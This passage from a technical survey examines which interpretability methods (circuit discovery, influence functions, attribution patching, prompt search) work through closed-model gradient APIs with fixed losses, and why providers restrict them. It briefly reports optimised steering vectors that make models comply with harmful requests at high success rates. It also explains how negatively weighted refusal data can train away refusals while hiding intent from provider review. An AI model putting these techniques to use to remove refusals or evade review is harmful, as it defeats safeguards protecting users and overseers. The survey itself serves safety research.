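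They represented the answer as a graph, called a circuit, whose nodes are features. They scored each node by estimating how the difference in log-probability between the two verb forms would change if the feature instead took its value from a sentence with a singular subject. For this they used a refined form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. Because the objective is a difference of log-probabilities, cross-entropy gradients are enough for this step if the API returns them at activations and lets the researcher set the intermediate values.

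The edges of the graph need more. An edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d represents the part of u's effect on the verb that passes through d. With m for the log-probability difference, the estimate is

effect ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (change in u)

The middle factor is the gradient of a later feature with respect to an earlier one. Marks and colleagues computed it by starting backward passes at the later features. For edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, they also subtracted the effects that passed through attention or MLP features in between.

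To test a circuit, the researchers replaced every node outside it with that node's average value and measured how much of the log-probability difference remained. Feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of it, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to preserve half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because some of their nodes are error terms, which hold whatever an autoencoder failed to reconstruct and can contain far more information than one neuron. When the researchers removed the error terms for the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed.

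They also used a circuit to repair a biased classifier, a linear one trained on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They traced the classifier's loss back to 67 features, read through them, and switched off the 55 that they judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data. This application needed only node scores, but they were computed from the loss of an attached classifier, which is a kind of probe. A service limited to losses on next-token probabilities could not have supplied them.

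### Tracing a concept to its training data

Training-data attribution asks which training examples caused a behaviour. The standard gradient-based tool is the influence function, which estimates how a measure of behaviour φ would change if a training example z had slightly more weight. Apart from the sign, it is

influence(z) = ∇φᵀ G⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L(z) is the training loss on that example, G is the matrix of the training loss's second derivatives, and all gradients are with respect to the model's weights. Researchers usually choose the cross-entropy of a particular response as φ. The trouble is that the scores then tend to favour training examples that share words with the response, even if the researcher is interested in something broader, such as malice.

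In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced φ with the activation of a probe direction or a sparse-autoencoder feature and left the rest of the formula unchanged. An earlier paper on image classifiers, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), also traced a probe's predictions back to training examples. Kowal and colleagues tested their method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and mathematics solutions with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic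 its answers were.

Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits. Training on all of the insecure-code data produced an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, but training only on the examples it ranked as most influential produced a score about ten times higher.

Changing the objective added almost nothing to the running time. For 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and the ordinary influence function took 1,161. Neither figure includes the time-consuming step of inverting G. So a provider has no computational reason to favour the output loss here.

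Kowal and colleagues also derived approximations that need less compute. One ignores G and the Jacobians, which reduces the formula to the dot product of the probe direction with the training loss's gradient at the probe's layer. A service that returned cross-entropy gradients at activations could supply that gradient. Two other approximations use no gradients. The first compares the activations on the training answer with those on the model's own answer, and took 142 seconds. The second projects the training example's activation onto the probe direction, and took 57 seconds.

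These shortcuts often worked well. On OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, the simplest one, the projection, gave the best result. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the full dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that the projection ranked safest also reached 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8. But the projection sometimes failed completely when the training data looked unlike the behaviour, as with mathematical mistakes that make a model malicious. The gradient of the concept was most valuable in these cases, where the bad examples are hardest to spot by reading.

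Some research on internal directions doesn't need an objective defined on the model's internals. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) constructed directions for concepts such as gender, language and grammatical number in ten open-weight models. One of their methods takes the gradient of the loss on "she" with respect to an activation, subtracts the corresponding gradient for "he" in the same context, and averages over many examples. Across 15 tasks, directions built from gradients were generally best for changing the model's behaviour, while directions built from activation values were best for detecting the concept. An API that returned activations and cross-entropy gradients would support this research, even if it couldn't differentiate a probe.

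### Searching for inputs that activate a feature

To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually run the model on a large body of text and read the passages where the feature is most active. They can also construct a prompt that activates it as strongly as possible, which may reveal patterns missing from the text.

Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so the researcher can't just follow the gradient. A common method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts with a random prompt and differentiates the objective with respect to the choice of token at each position. The gradient gives a rough estimate of the effect of every possible replacement. GCG tries a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats. The objective can be almost anything. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) used a descendant of GCG to activate 205 sparse-autoencoder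 features and, in other tasks, to increase a logit difference.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared several methods for finding prompts that strongly activate a feature, using 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. GCG, which uses gradients, found a stronger prompt than BEAST on 56.4% of the features. BEAST only runs the model forward, adding tokens that the model considers likely and keeping the versions that activate the feature most. It did slightly better than GCG in the last layers. Their own method, also called ADAPT, starts with a search like BEAST's and then mixes gradient-guided replacements with likely tokens. It beat GCG on 70.4% of features and BEAST on 84.0%.

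The gradient was a noisy guide. The replacements GCG tried that improved the prompt were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. ADAPT also differs from BEAST in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of gradients. Still, it suggests that a researcher who can read a feature's activation but can't differentiate it could do useful work, though they would miss some of the strongest prompts. A researcher who can't even read the activation has no objective to search on.

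### Methods that change the backward pass

No choice of objective can change the Jacobians of the model's layers. Several interpretability methods replace these Jacobians with something simpler, so choosing an objective isn't enough to implement them.

The best-known example is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs with sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. On an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder gave the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts, all of which the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

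To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms so that the replacement reproduces the original model's activations exactly. They then run a backward pass from each feature they want to explain, starting at its value before the activation threshold. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors constant and block gradients through the original MLPs, which leaves only linear connections between features. Each earlier feature contributes its activation times its gradient. These contributions, together with those from the input tokens and error terms, add up to the later feature's value before the threshold.

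Changing the objective can't reproduce the gradient obtained by holding a normalisation step's divisor constant. Suppose the step divides the vector (3, 4) by its root-mean-square size, about 3.54. The true gradient of the first output is about (0.18, −0.14), because increasing either input also increases the divisor. With the divisor held constant, the gradient is about (0.28, 0). Scaling (3, 4) up or down doesn't change the normalised result, so every true gradient through this step is at right angles to (3, 4). The vector (0.28, 0) isn't, so no objective computed from the normalised vector can produce it under the ordinary rules of differentiation.

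A graph also takes many backward passes, and the number grows in proportion to the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features at each token position, so a 50-token prompt could need about 5,000 passes. They usually prune the graph afterwards, which removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained effect on the output.

Holding the attention pattern constant limits what the graph can explain. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the letters of the acronym, but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the method leaves out. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, has since added graphs that trace the queries and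 keys behind attention patterns.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library for making attribution graphs. At first, users could trace a graph back only from the model's most likely next tokens. Version 0.4.0, released in February 2026, also lets them start from any token they choose or any vector as wide as the residual stream, such as the direction for a logit difference (Decode Research, *Releases*).

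The library now supports custom targets, but the example in the release notes uses the vectors that convert the final residual stream into logits, which suggests that a custom direction applies at the end of the model. A researcher who wants to start from a probe in a middle layer may have to modify the code, which is possible because the library runs on weights the researcher holds. The package page for *circuit-tracer* lists open models of up to 27 billion parameters and no closed ones.

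Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply similar changes to ordinary neurons, so they don't need to train a transcoder. They too hold attention patterns and normalisation divisors constant. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, and they hold that number constant as well. Where the model multiplies two values a and b, they halve the gradient, because activation times gradient would otherwise credit ab to each factor and the contributions would add up to twice the output.

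Arora and colleagues tested the modified gradient on Llama 3.1 8B with the same verb-agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and the modified gradient took one backward pass, compared with ten for the averaged gradient. The modified gradient accounts for only part of the improvement over the earlier figure of 1,500 neurons, because Arora and colleagues also studied a different model and measured neurons inside the MLP instead of at its output. Measuring inside the MLP by itself made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

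They also computed the gradient of one neuron with respect to another, which requires both an internal objective and modified rules. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with especially clear descriptions. Suppressing the neurons associated with Texas made the model name the capital of a different state.

Other methods need only the modified backward rules. *Latent Feature Attribution*, a guide to the LXT library for tracing predictions through a model, starts from the highest logit. LXT replaces a Llama model's backward rules, then multiplies each layer's activations by their gradients to estimate how much each token contributed. If a provider offered that logit as a built-in objective and returned its gradient at every layer using the standard backward rules, the researcher would still get different numbers from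 LXT's.

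## What research can proceed on output losses, and does substituting cross-entropy change the findings?

Many methods use the log-probability of some text as their objective, so a fixed cross-entropy loss is enough for them, provided the service returns the right gradients or lets the caller apply them. But when a researcher wants a different output metric, usually a logit difference, substituting cross-entropy on the correct answer can change which parts of a model appear to matter.

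| Method | Objective | Gradient with respect to |
|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND | cross-entropy on a factual token and on an alternative | the weights |
| Influence functions | log-probability of a completion, and the training loss on each candidate example | the weights |
| Optimised steering vectors | log-probability of a target completion | a vector added to the residual stream |
| Attribution patching | usually a logit difference between two answers | activations |

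Gradient-guided prompt search also works with a built-in loss when the goal is to find a prompt that makes a chosen completion likely, because this requires only the cross-entropy gradient at the input embeddings.

### Learning a feature from weight gradients

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, learned directions for gender, race and religion from the gradients of ordinary token prediction. Take the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best she could", with a blank in place of "she". They compute the cross-entropy gradient for the model's weights twice, once with "she" as the target and once with "he". A small network compresses the gradient for "she", written g, into a single number h, and then tries to reconstruct the difference between the two gradients from h alone:

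h = tanh(w_e·g + b_e)

predicted difference = h·w_d + b_d

The vectors w_e, w_d and b_d each have one entry for every model weight under study. Both losses come from the same context, so subtracting one from the other gives the logit difference between the two pronouns. The network therefore learns what the gradients of many such logit differences have in common.

The method worked well for gender. Across seven models, from DistilBERT to two Llama models with three billion parameters each, the correlation between h and the gender of the pronoun averaged 0.98 on test sentences. It fell to 0.88 when the test included neutral words, for which h should be zero. The Llama models did worse on religion, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.71 for Christian versus Muslim. Drechsel and Herbold suspect this is because the tokenizer splits many of the religious terms into several tokens.

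Adding a multiple of the predicted difference to the weights changes the model permanently. Drechsel and Herbold used this to reduce gender bias and ranked the result against other methods from 0 to 1 on two bias tests. The original models scored 0.17 and the modified ones 0.46. INLP, which removes the directions a classifier can use to predict gender, scored 0.67 alone and 0.88 when applied to the modified models. The results for race and religion were weaker, and some of the modified models lost general language ability.

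To train this network, the researcher needs the weight gradients themselves. For a model with three billion weights, one gradient takes about 6 GB at two bytes per number. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *The GRADIEND Python Package*, reduce the size by pruning. In their example, they average the gradients of eight samples and keep only the largest 10% of entries. A server that returned just those entries would send about 0.6 GB per example. They also used the package to compare 45 pairs of feature classes in a multilingual BERT model, looking at the 1,000 weights each learned feature affected most. Related features often shared some of these weights, particularly German grammatical changes that involve the same form of the article.

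A service that applies gradients without returning them could support a simpler version. In their later comparison of ten models, Drechsel and Herbold got the strongest changes in behaviour by averaging the weight-gradient differences, with no extra network. A caller could submit each sentence with both pronouns as targets, give the two targets weights of opposite sign, let the server accumulate the gradients, and take one step. On Tinker, the step would change only the LoRA matrices, so it would approximate the published method.

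The same comparison included directions built from activation gradients. These changed the model's behaviour about twice as much as directions built from activation values, when the intervention could lower a language-modelling score by at most 1%. Position may be part of the reason. At the point where the model predicts the pronoun, its activations are the same whichever pronoun comes next, so activation values there can't be used to distinguish the pronouns. The gradient differs between pronouns because the loss uses the candidate pronoun as its target. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used all layers together instead of selecting one.

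### Influence functions and steering vectors

The standard influence function needs only built-in losses because it measures behaviour by the log-probability of a completion. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation for the matrix of second derivatives, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that influence fell almost to zero when a training text contained the key phrases in reverse order. For a broad trait such as malice, though, the more recent Concept Influence, which measures behaviour with a probe's score, did better.

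A researcher can get a crude version of influence from a service that returns no gradients at all. If the server takes one small gradient step on a training example z, with learning rate η, the log-probability φ of the completion changes by approximately

Δφ ≈ −η ∇φᵀ∇L(z)

This is the influence formula without the second-derivative matrix, and the researcher can measure it by scoring the completion before and after the step. Testing a thousand candidate examples would take a thousand steps, each starting from the same saved weights. The optimizer's step would also have to be proportional to the gradient. On a LoRA service, the result would cover only the trainable matrices. A larger obstacle is that outsiders rarely have a closed model's pretraining data, so they can usually test only their own fine-tuning examples or texts they suspect were in the training set.

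Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream at some layer to change what the model writes. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, find such a vector by gradient descent on a single example. One of their objectives is the log-probability of a completion the researcher wants, such as the start of a compliant answer to a harmful request. Vectors optimised this way transferred to other requests, with a 96.9% success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts.

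Cross-entropy is already the intended loss here. If the server adds a vector v to the residual stream at every position in a layer, the gradient for v is the sum of that layer's activation gradients over all positions. The service must therefore let the caller modify the residual stream during the forward pass and must return the gradient at the same point. A provider could do both without accepting custom objectives.

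### When the metric is the objective

Researchers use activation patching to find which components of a model produce a behaviour. They run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", but replace one component's activation with the stored value. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component probably carries the relevant information.

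This takes a forward pass for every component, which soon becomes expensive. GPT-2 small, a model with only 117 million parameters, has 32,491 connections between its attention heads, MLPs, input and output, as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every replacement from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated change in m ≈ (a′ − a)ᵀ ∇_a m

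Here a is an activation, a′ is its value in the other run, and m is the metric. In ordinary activation patching, the researcher can choose m after the model has run, because m only scores the outputs. In attribution patching, m is the objective, so a provider that fixes the loss also fixes the metric.

The best-known comparison of metrics, Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), used ordinary activation patching. They scored the same kinds of experiment with the probability of the correct answer, a logit difference, and the KL divergence from the clean run's output. In one task, indirect object identification, GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". To corrupt the prompt, they changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They restored the attention heads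 one at a time, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

Earlier researchers had mapped this circuit by hand and found two heads that lower the score of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads when they used the logit difference or KL divergence, but missed head 11.10 when they used probability.

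Probability missed head 11.10 because the model gave "Mary" an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. Detection required a fall of 0.027, and restoring head 11.10 produced a fall of 0.022. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability started at 0.0005, and neither harmful head was detectable by probability, though both were still detectable by logit difference.

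For the other heads, the choice of metric mattered much less. With either probability or the logit difference, the researchers found three of the four heads that suppress the repeated name and one of the three that copy the correct name. They missed the other two copying heads because changing the second "John" doesn't test everything those heads do.

The metric had a larger effect on a second task, locating where GPT-2 XL processes facts about a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and calculated the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to the effect at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect when measured with probability, and the middle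 tokens did when measured with the logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda's comparison used probability, so these results don't directly measure how substituting cross-entropy would change the findings. A cross-entropy gradient is the gradient of log-probability, which can change a lot when a small probability changes only slightly. If restoring head 11.10 lowers the probability from 0.03 to 0.008, the log-probability falls by about 1.3. So a researcher using cross-entropy might well have found the head that was missed with probability.

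### Why the metrics disagree

Log-probability has a different problem because it mixes evidence for the target with evidence against every other token. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as a lack of specificity. On the names task, a head that raises the scores of all names increases the log-probability of "Mary" even if it doesn't help distinguish Mary from John.

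A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the effect. Suppose "Mary", "John" and "the" have logits of 1, 0 and 2, so "Mary" has a probability of 0.24. The table shows what happens when three components act on these logits.

| What the component does | Change in logit difference, Mary − John | Change in log-probability of "Mary" | Change in probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| raises both names by 2 | 0 | +0.86 | +0.33 |
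| raises "Mary" by 1 and lowers "John" by 1 | +2 | +0.69 | +0.24 |
| lowers "the" by 1 | 0 | +0.55 | +0.18 |

Only the component in the middle row makes one name more likely relative to the other. Ranking by log-probability puts it second, behind a component that only makes the model more likely to output a name.

The same pattern appears in the gradient. The gradient of the log-probability of "Mary" with respect to the three logits is (0.76, −0.09, −0.67), so most of the negative gradient is on "the". Attribution patching would give the component that raises both names a score of about 1.33 and the one that distinguishes between them about 0.85. With the logit difference, whose gradient is (1, −1, 0), the scores are 0 and 2.

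Whether this counts as an error depends on the research question. A researcher would want to include the component that favours names when studying why the model said "Mary" at all, but not when studying how it chose between Mary and John.

Saturation is a separate problem. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the target's logit is 1 − p, where p is the target's probability. At p = 0.997 this slope is 0.003, so a component that raises the "Mary" logit by 2 barely changes the log-probability. For the probability, the slope is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the same logit increase of 2 can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability.

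The choice between cross-entropy and logit difference matters more for attribution patching than for forward experiments. Researchers usually study prompts where the model gives the correct answer a high probability, and the cross-entropy gradient is smallest on those prompts. The gradient's overall size doesn't affect how components rank on a single prompt, but an average over many prompts gives more weight to those where the correct answer had a lower probability. The logit difference doesn't add this weighting at the output, because its gradient with respect to the logits is the same on every prompt.

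The logit difference can mislead too. In a corrupted run, "John" might lead the correct answer, "Mary", by 4 logits. A patch that damages the model and makes all its logits equal would raise the difference from −4 to 0, as if it had restored the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer separately and computing several metrics, although when the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

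In a forward experiment, an extra metric takes almost no extra compute, whereas each new objective normally needs another backward pass. This check needs only two backward passes, one for the cross-entropy gradient of each name. Each gives the gradient of that name's log-probability with the sign reversed, so subtracting one from the other gives the gradient of the logit difference. A researcher whose service accepts any target token and returns activation gradients therefore has little reason to report only cross-entropy on the correct answer.

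### Circuits found with different objectives

The metric a researcher cares about isn't always the best one to differentiate. Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on six tasks. Three tasks used a logit difference as the metric, and three used a difference in total probability, such as the probability of all plural verbs minus that of all singular ones. They scored every connection by attribution patching, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced the rest with values from a corrupted prompt. They measured how much of the task metric remained, with a score of 1 meaning the circuit reproduced the full model's performance.

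They wanted to compare each task metric with KL divergence, which works for any task because it needs no list of right and wrong answers. But plain attribution patching can't use KL divergence, because the method takes the gradient at the clean prompt, where the output and the reference are the same distribution. The divergence is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero.

Hanna and colleagues solved this with integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over five blends of the clean and corrupted input embeddings. The gradient of the KL divergence is no longer zero away from the clean prompt. As in distillation, the reference distribution is constant, so a weighted cross-entropy has the same gradient as the KL divergence. A service could therefore support this method with a built-in loss if it accepted blended embeddings and enough target tokens at each position.

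On the names task, circuits from logit-difference gradients levelled off at a score of about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8. Circuits from KL divergence did not have this shortfall, even though the final test used the logit difference. On another task, in which the model completes phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a category, KL divergence with integrated gradients produced a circuit of 2,000 connections that matched the full model. Plain attribution patching with the task metric got only halfway to the full model's performance.

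The KL circuit in that second result outperformed even circuits based on exact patching. Hanna and colleagues suspect that it may have left out important heads that hurt performance, which would improve its score without making it a better account of the model.

The averaging also seems to help with saturation. It produced much better circuits than a single gradient on two of the three tasks scored by probability, and on one of the three scored by a logit difference. This fits with the probability often being close to 0 or 1 at the clean prompt, but six tasks that differ in other ways are not enough to confirm that explanation.

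In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of comparison on a larger scale, with models of up to 8 billion parameters and tasks including arithmetic and school science questions. They used the logit difference as their metric, citing Zhang and Nanda, but accepted that no metric is perfect because the metric partly defines the task. They also separated two goals that earlier papers had often confused, using a different score for each. One score is higher for circuits made of components that help the model, and the other is higher for circuits that behave like the full model, including the components that hurt it.

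Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average on both scores. On the score for matching the full model, where 0 is perfect, it reached 0.00 for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder science questions it scored 0.22, slightly worse than plain attribution patching at 0.18. All of these scores came from gradients that a caller can build by subtracting cross-entropies.

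The benchmark also included a method that trains a mask over the model's connections to preserve its outputs, an aim researchers often express as a low KL divergence. On the names task in a small Qwen model, the mask scored 0.03 and attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.02. On multiple-choice questions, the mask scored 0.20 and attribution patching scored 0.08. The two methods differ in much more than their objective, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the metric.

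Later entrants improved on these baselines in other ways. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used the same benchmark, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects were particularly successful. Neither approach requires a new kind of objective.

*Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) provides more direct evidence on cross-entropy, though from a different problem. Its algorithm uses KL divergence from a teacher model to decide which layers to patch. The researchers also tried perplexity, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy. The two gave similar results on classification, but KL divergence was more consistent on text generation. The results were probably similar because a strong teacher usually gives the correct token a high probability, so matching the teacher is nearly the same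 as predicting the text. Substituting cross-entropy is riskier when the model under study is often wrong or when several answers are reasonable.

### Using an open model in place of a closed one

If a closed model's service doesn't provide the gradient a researcher needs, they can compute it on an open model and hope the finding carries over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable this substitution is. They compared four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. All the tasks were classification, including yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), multiple-choice reading comprehension, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

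They needed a measurement that works through an API that returns only a few log-probabilities. To compare two answers, they used the log-odds, log p(yes) − log p(no), which equals the logit difference. It is also a linear function of the model's final normalised activation, so it gives limited information about the model's internal state. To find which parts of the input an answer depended on, they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds. This method requires no gradients and works the same way on open and closed models.

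On BoolQ, models' log-odds were more similar than the effects of deleting a sentence. The researchers measured agreement between two models as the share of variance in one model's scores explained by a linear fit to the other's scores. The median over all pairs was 0.72 for the log-odds and 0.45 for the deletion effects. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.67 and 0.40, and the lowest agreement on sentence deletions was 0.03. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, the median agreement on effects across all pairs fell to 0.17.

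Part of the gap comes from pooling questions with different correct answers. Two models that both answer correctly will have high log-odds on the questions whose answer is yes and low log-odds on the rest, which creates a strong correlation even if their confidence is otherwise unrelated. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the two figures were 0.50 and 0.43. Among those that both models also got right, agreement was higher on the deletions (0.56) than on the log-odds (0.21). So agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons, and can underestimate it as well as overestimate it.

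The surrogate worked best when the evidence was concentrated in one sentence. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage had the most influence on GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Other pairs of models followed the same pattern. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts on which it would predict GPT-4o accurately.

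Similar internals were an even worse guide. Among the open models, average attention patterns agreed closely (median 0.90) but explained only about 0.2% of the variation in the deletion effects. The models' final activations moved by similar amounts when a sentence was deleted, but the direction of movement relative to the yes-or-no axis agreed poorly (median 0.20), and an API user measures only the movement along that axis.

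These figures probably overstate how well gradient results transfer between models. A gradient on the open model only approximates the effect of a deletion, which adds error on top of the difference between the models. Chlenski and colleagues also did not test whether claims about a particular head or feature transfer, and these are more specific than claims about which sentence mattered. An open model's probe gradient is therefore mainly evidence about that model.

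If a closed service returned cross-entropy gradients at the input embeddings, researchers would need an open surrogate model only for internal objectives. They could compute the log-odds gradient on the closed model and compare it with the open model's gradient on the same prompts. The comparison would show on which prompts the two models are at least sensitive to the same words.

Without gradients, a researcher can still run the deletion test, but only if the service returns log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs did not return them.

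## Why would a provider fix the loss, and what have researchers and regulators asked for?

When a provider fixes the loss, customers send only tokens and numbers, and only the provider's code accesses the weights. This makes a gradient API safer and more efficient to run. It is less clear whether these benefits come from the fixed list of losses or from other features of the interface.

### The provider's case

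If customers could run their own programs on the machines that hold the weights, a malicious customer or someone using a stolen account might copy the weights, read other customers' data or run the model without leaving a record. The provider would have to contain every program or check it in advance. AI companies face the same risk from their own employees and from AI agents that do research for them. An interface that accepts only data could let many of these employees and agents work without direct access to the weights.

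The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, gives providers another reason for caution. Developers who sign it agree to let only the necessary software and people reach unreleased weights through an interface, to review the interface's code for leaks, and to harden it with measures such as output limits. Each operation a provider adds to a gradient API therefore adds code to review.

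Fixed losses also help the provider process many customers' requests together. On a LoRA service, each customer trains different small matrices, but all customers share the same large frozen model. If all requests follow the same sequence of operations, the server can load each frozen matrix once and apply it to many customers' tokens. A request that starts its backward pass at layer 20, or takes the gradient of a gradient, doesn't fit this sequence.

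A third benefit is that a fixed loss helps keep the architecture secret. A customer can train on cross-entropy without knowing how many layers the model has or how wide its residual stream is, and a company with a closed model may regard both as trade secrets. Requests are also easier to review, because when the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, a reviewer can read the training text and see what the customer wants the model to write.

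Freely chosen objectives can also reveal more about the weights than a built-in loss does. A gradient depends on the model's weights, so any gradient the server returns carries some information about them, and a caller who chooses the objective partly controls what that information is. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent someone from reconstructing a model, because some quantities computed from the weights reveal more than a small sample of the weights would.

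### How much restriction is left?

A caller who can give any target token any positive or negative weight can already train on any differentiable function of the log-probabilities. A fixed loss with free token weights therefore restricts objectives on the outputs very little, and mainly rules out objectives on the model's internals. Some of the provider's reasons for fixing the loss justify that restriction much better than others.

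A researcher can request the gradient of a linear probe's score by sending only a layer, a position and the probe's vector. For a residual stream with 8,192 entries, that vector takes 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number. The vector is data, like a list of token weights, and the provider's own code would do all the computing, so the argument against running outside code doesn't support fixing the loss.

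Batching is a somewhat better reason to fix the loss. The server could process a probe request alongside ordinary ones and add the probe's vector to the upstream gradient when the backward pass reaches the right layer. This would waste some computation on the layers above, where the probe's gradient is zero, but other customers wouldn't have to wait. The provider would still have to build and maintain the feature, probably on a model split across many machines.

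Keeping the architecture secret is harder when callers can define objectives on a model's internals, because they have to know which layers exist and how long the vector should be. But a service limited to outputs can leak such details too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators may be able to infer a model's hidden dimensions from its log-probabilities, which a caller needs for almost any custom loss on the outputs.

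A provider could also train the probe and keep it on its own servers. The researcher would send labelled examples and then refer to the trained probe by name. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, note that a researcher may not need to see the activations a probe is trained on. With this design, the researcher wouldn't need to know the width of the residual stream either.

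Free token weights weaken the argument about review the most. The same set of polite refusals trains a model to refuse if each token has a weight of 1, but trains it not to refuse if each has a weight of −1. With Tinker's custom-loss call, the provider receives coefficients such as −0.25 and 0.50 without the rule that produced them. A provider would learn more about a request's purpose from an objective written in a restricted language.

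A provider that lets callers set token weights freely already gives them a wide choice of objectives. Keeping the gradients on the server therefore protects against leaks better than shortening the list of losses. Internal objectives would widen the choice further, so leaks remain something of a concern if the server returns the gradients.

Soon after Tinker launched, one view in AI safety was that a similar interface could serve most research at AI companies, and that the main exception was work on model internals. Some researchers replied that a few simple operations, such as reading the residual stream and adding vectors to it, would cover most of that work too. These two operations would be enough to train probes and test steering vectors, but neither computes a gradient, so researchers still couldn't differentiate a probe's score.

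They would also bring new risks. Bucknall and Trager observe that any increase in access gives an attacker more to exploit. A provider also can't rely on tight output limits to stop theft if it routinely sends out files as large as 20 GB, the size of a million activations with 10,000 entries each.

### What researchers needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager made the most detailed survey of what outside researchers want from such an interface. They divided access into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and getting background information such as the training data. Fine-tuning with a custom loss belongs to the second category and viewing gradients to the third, so their scheme separates the choice of objective from who receives the resulting gradients.

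They defined gradient access as seeing the gradient of a given loss with respect to the model's weights. Yet two of their three example publications use other gradients. Attribution patching needs gradients with respect to activations. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article about image models, searches for inputs that strongly activate a neuron, which requires an internal objective and gradients with respect to the input. A provider could meet the definition without supporting either method.

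Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers published since 2020 to find out what model access researchers had used. They started with papers from five organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and added others that cited those papers.
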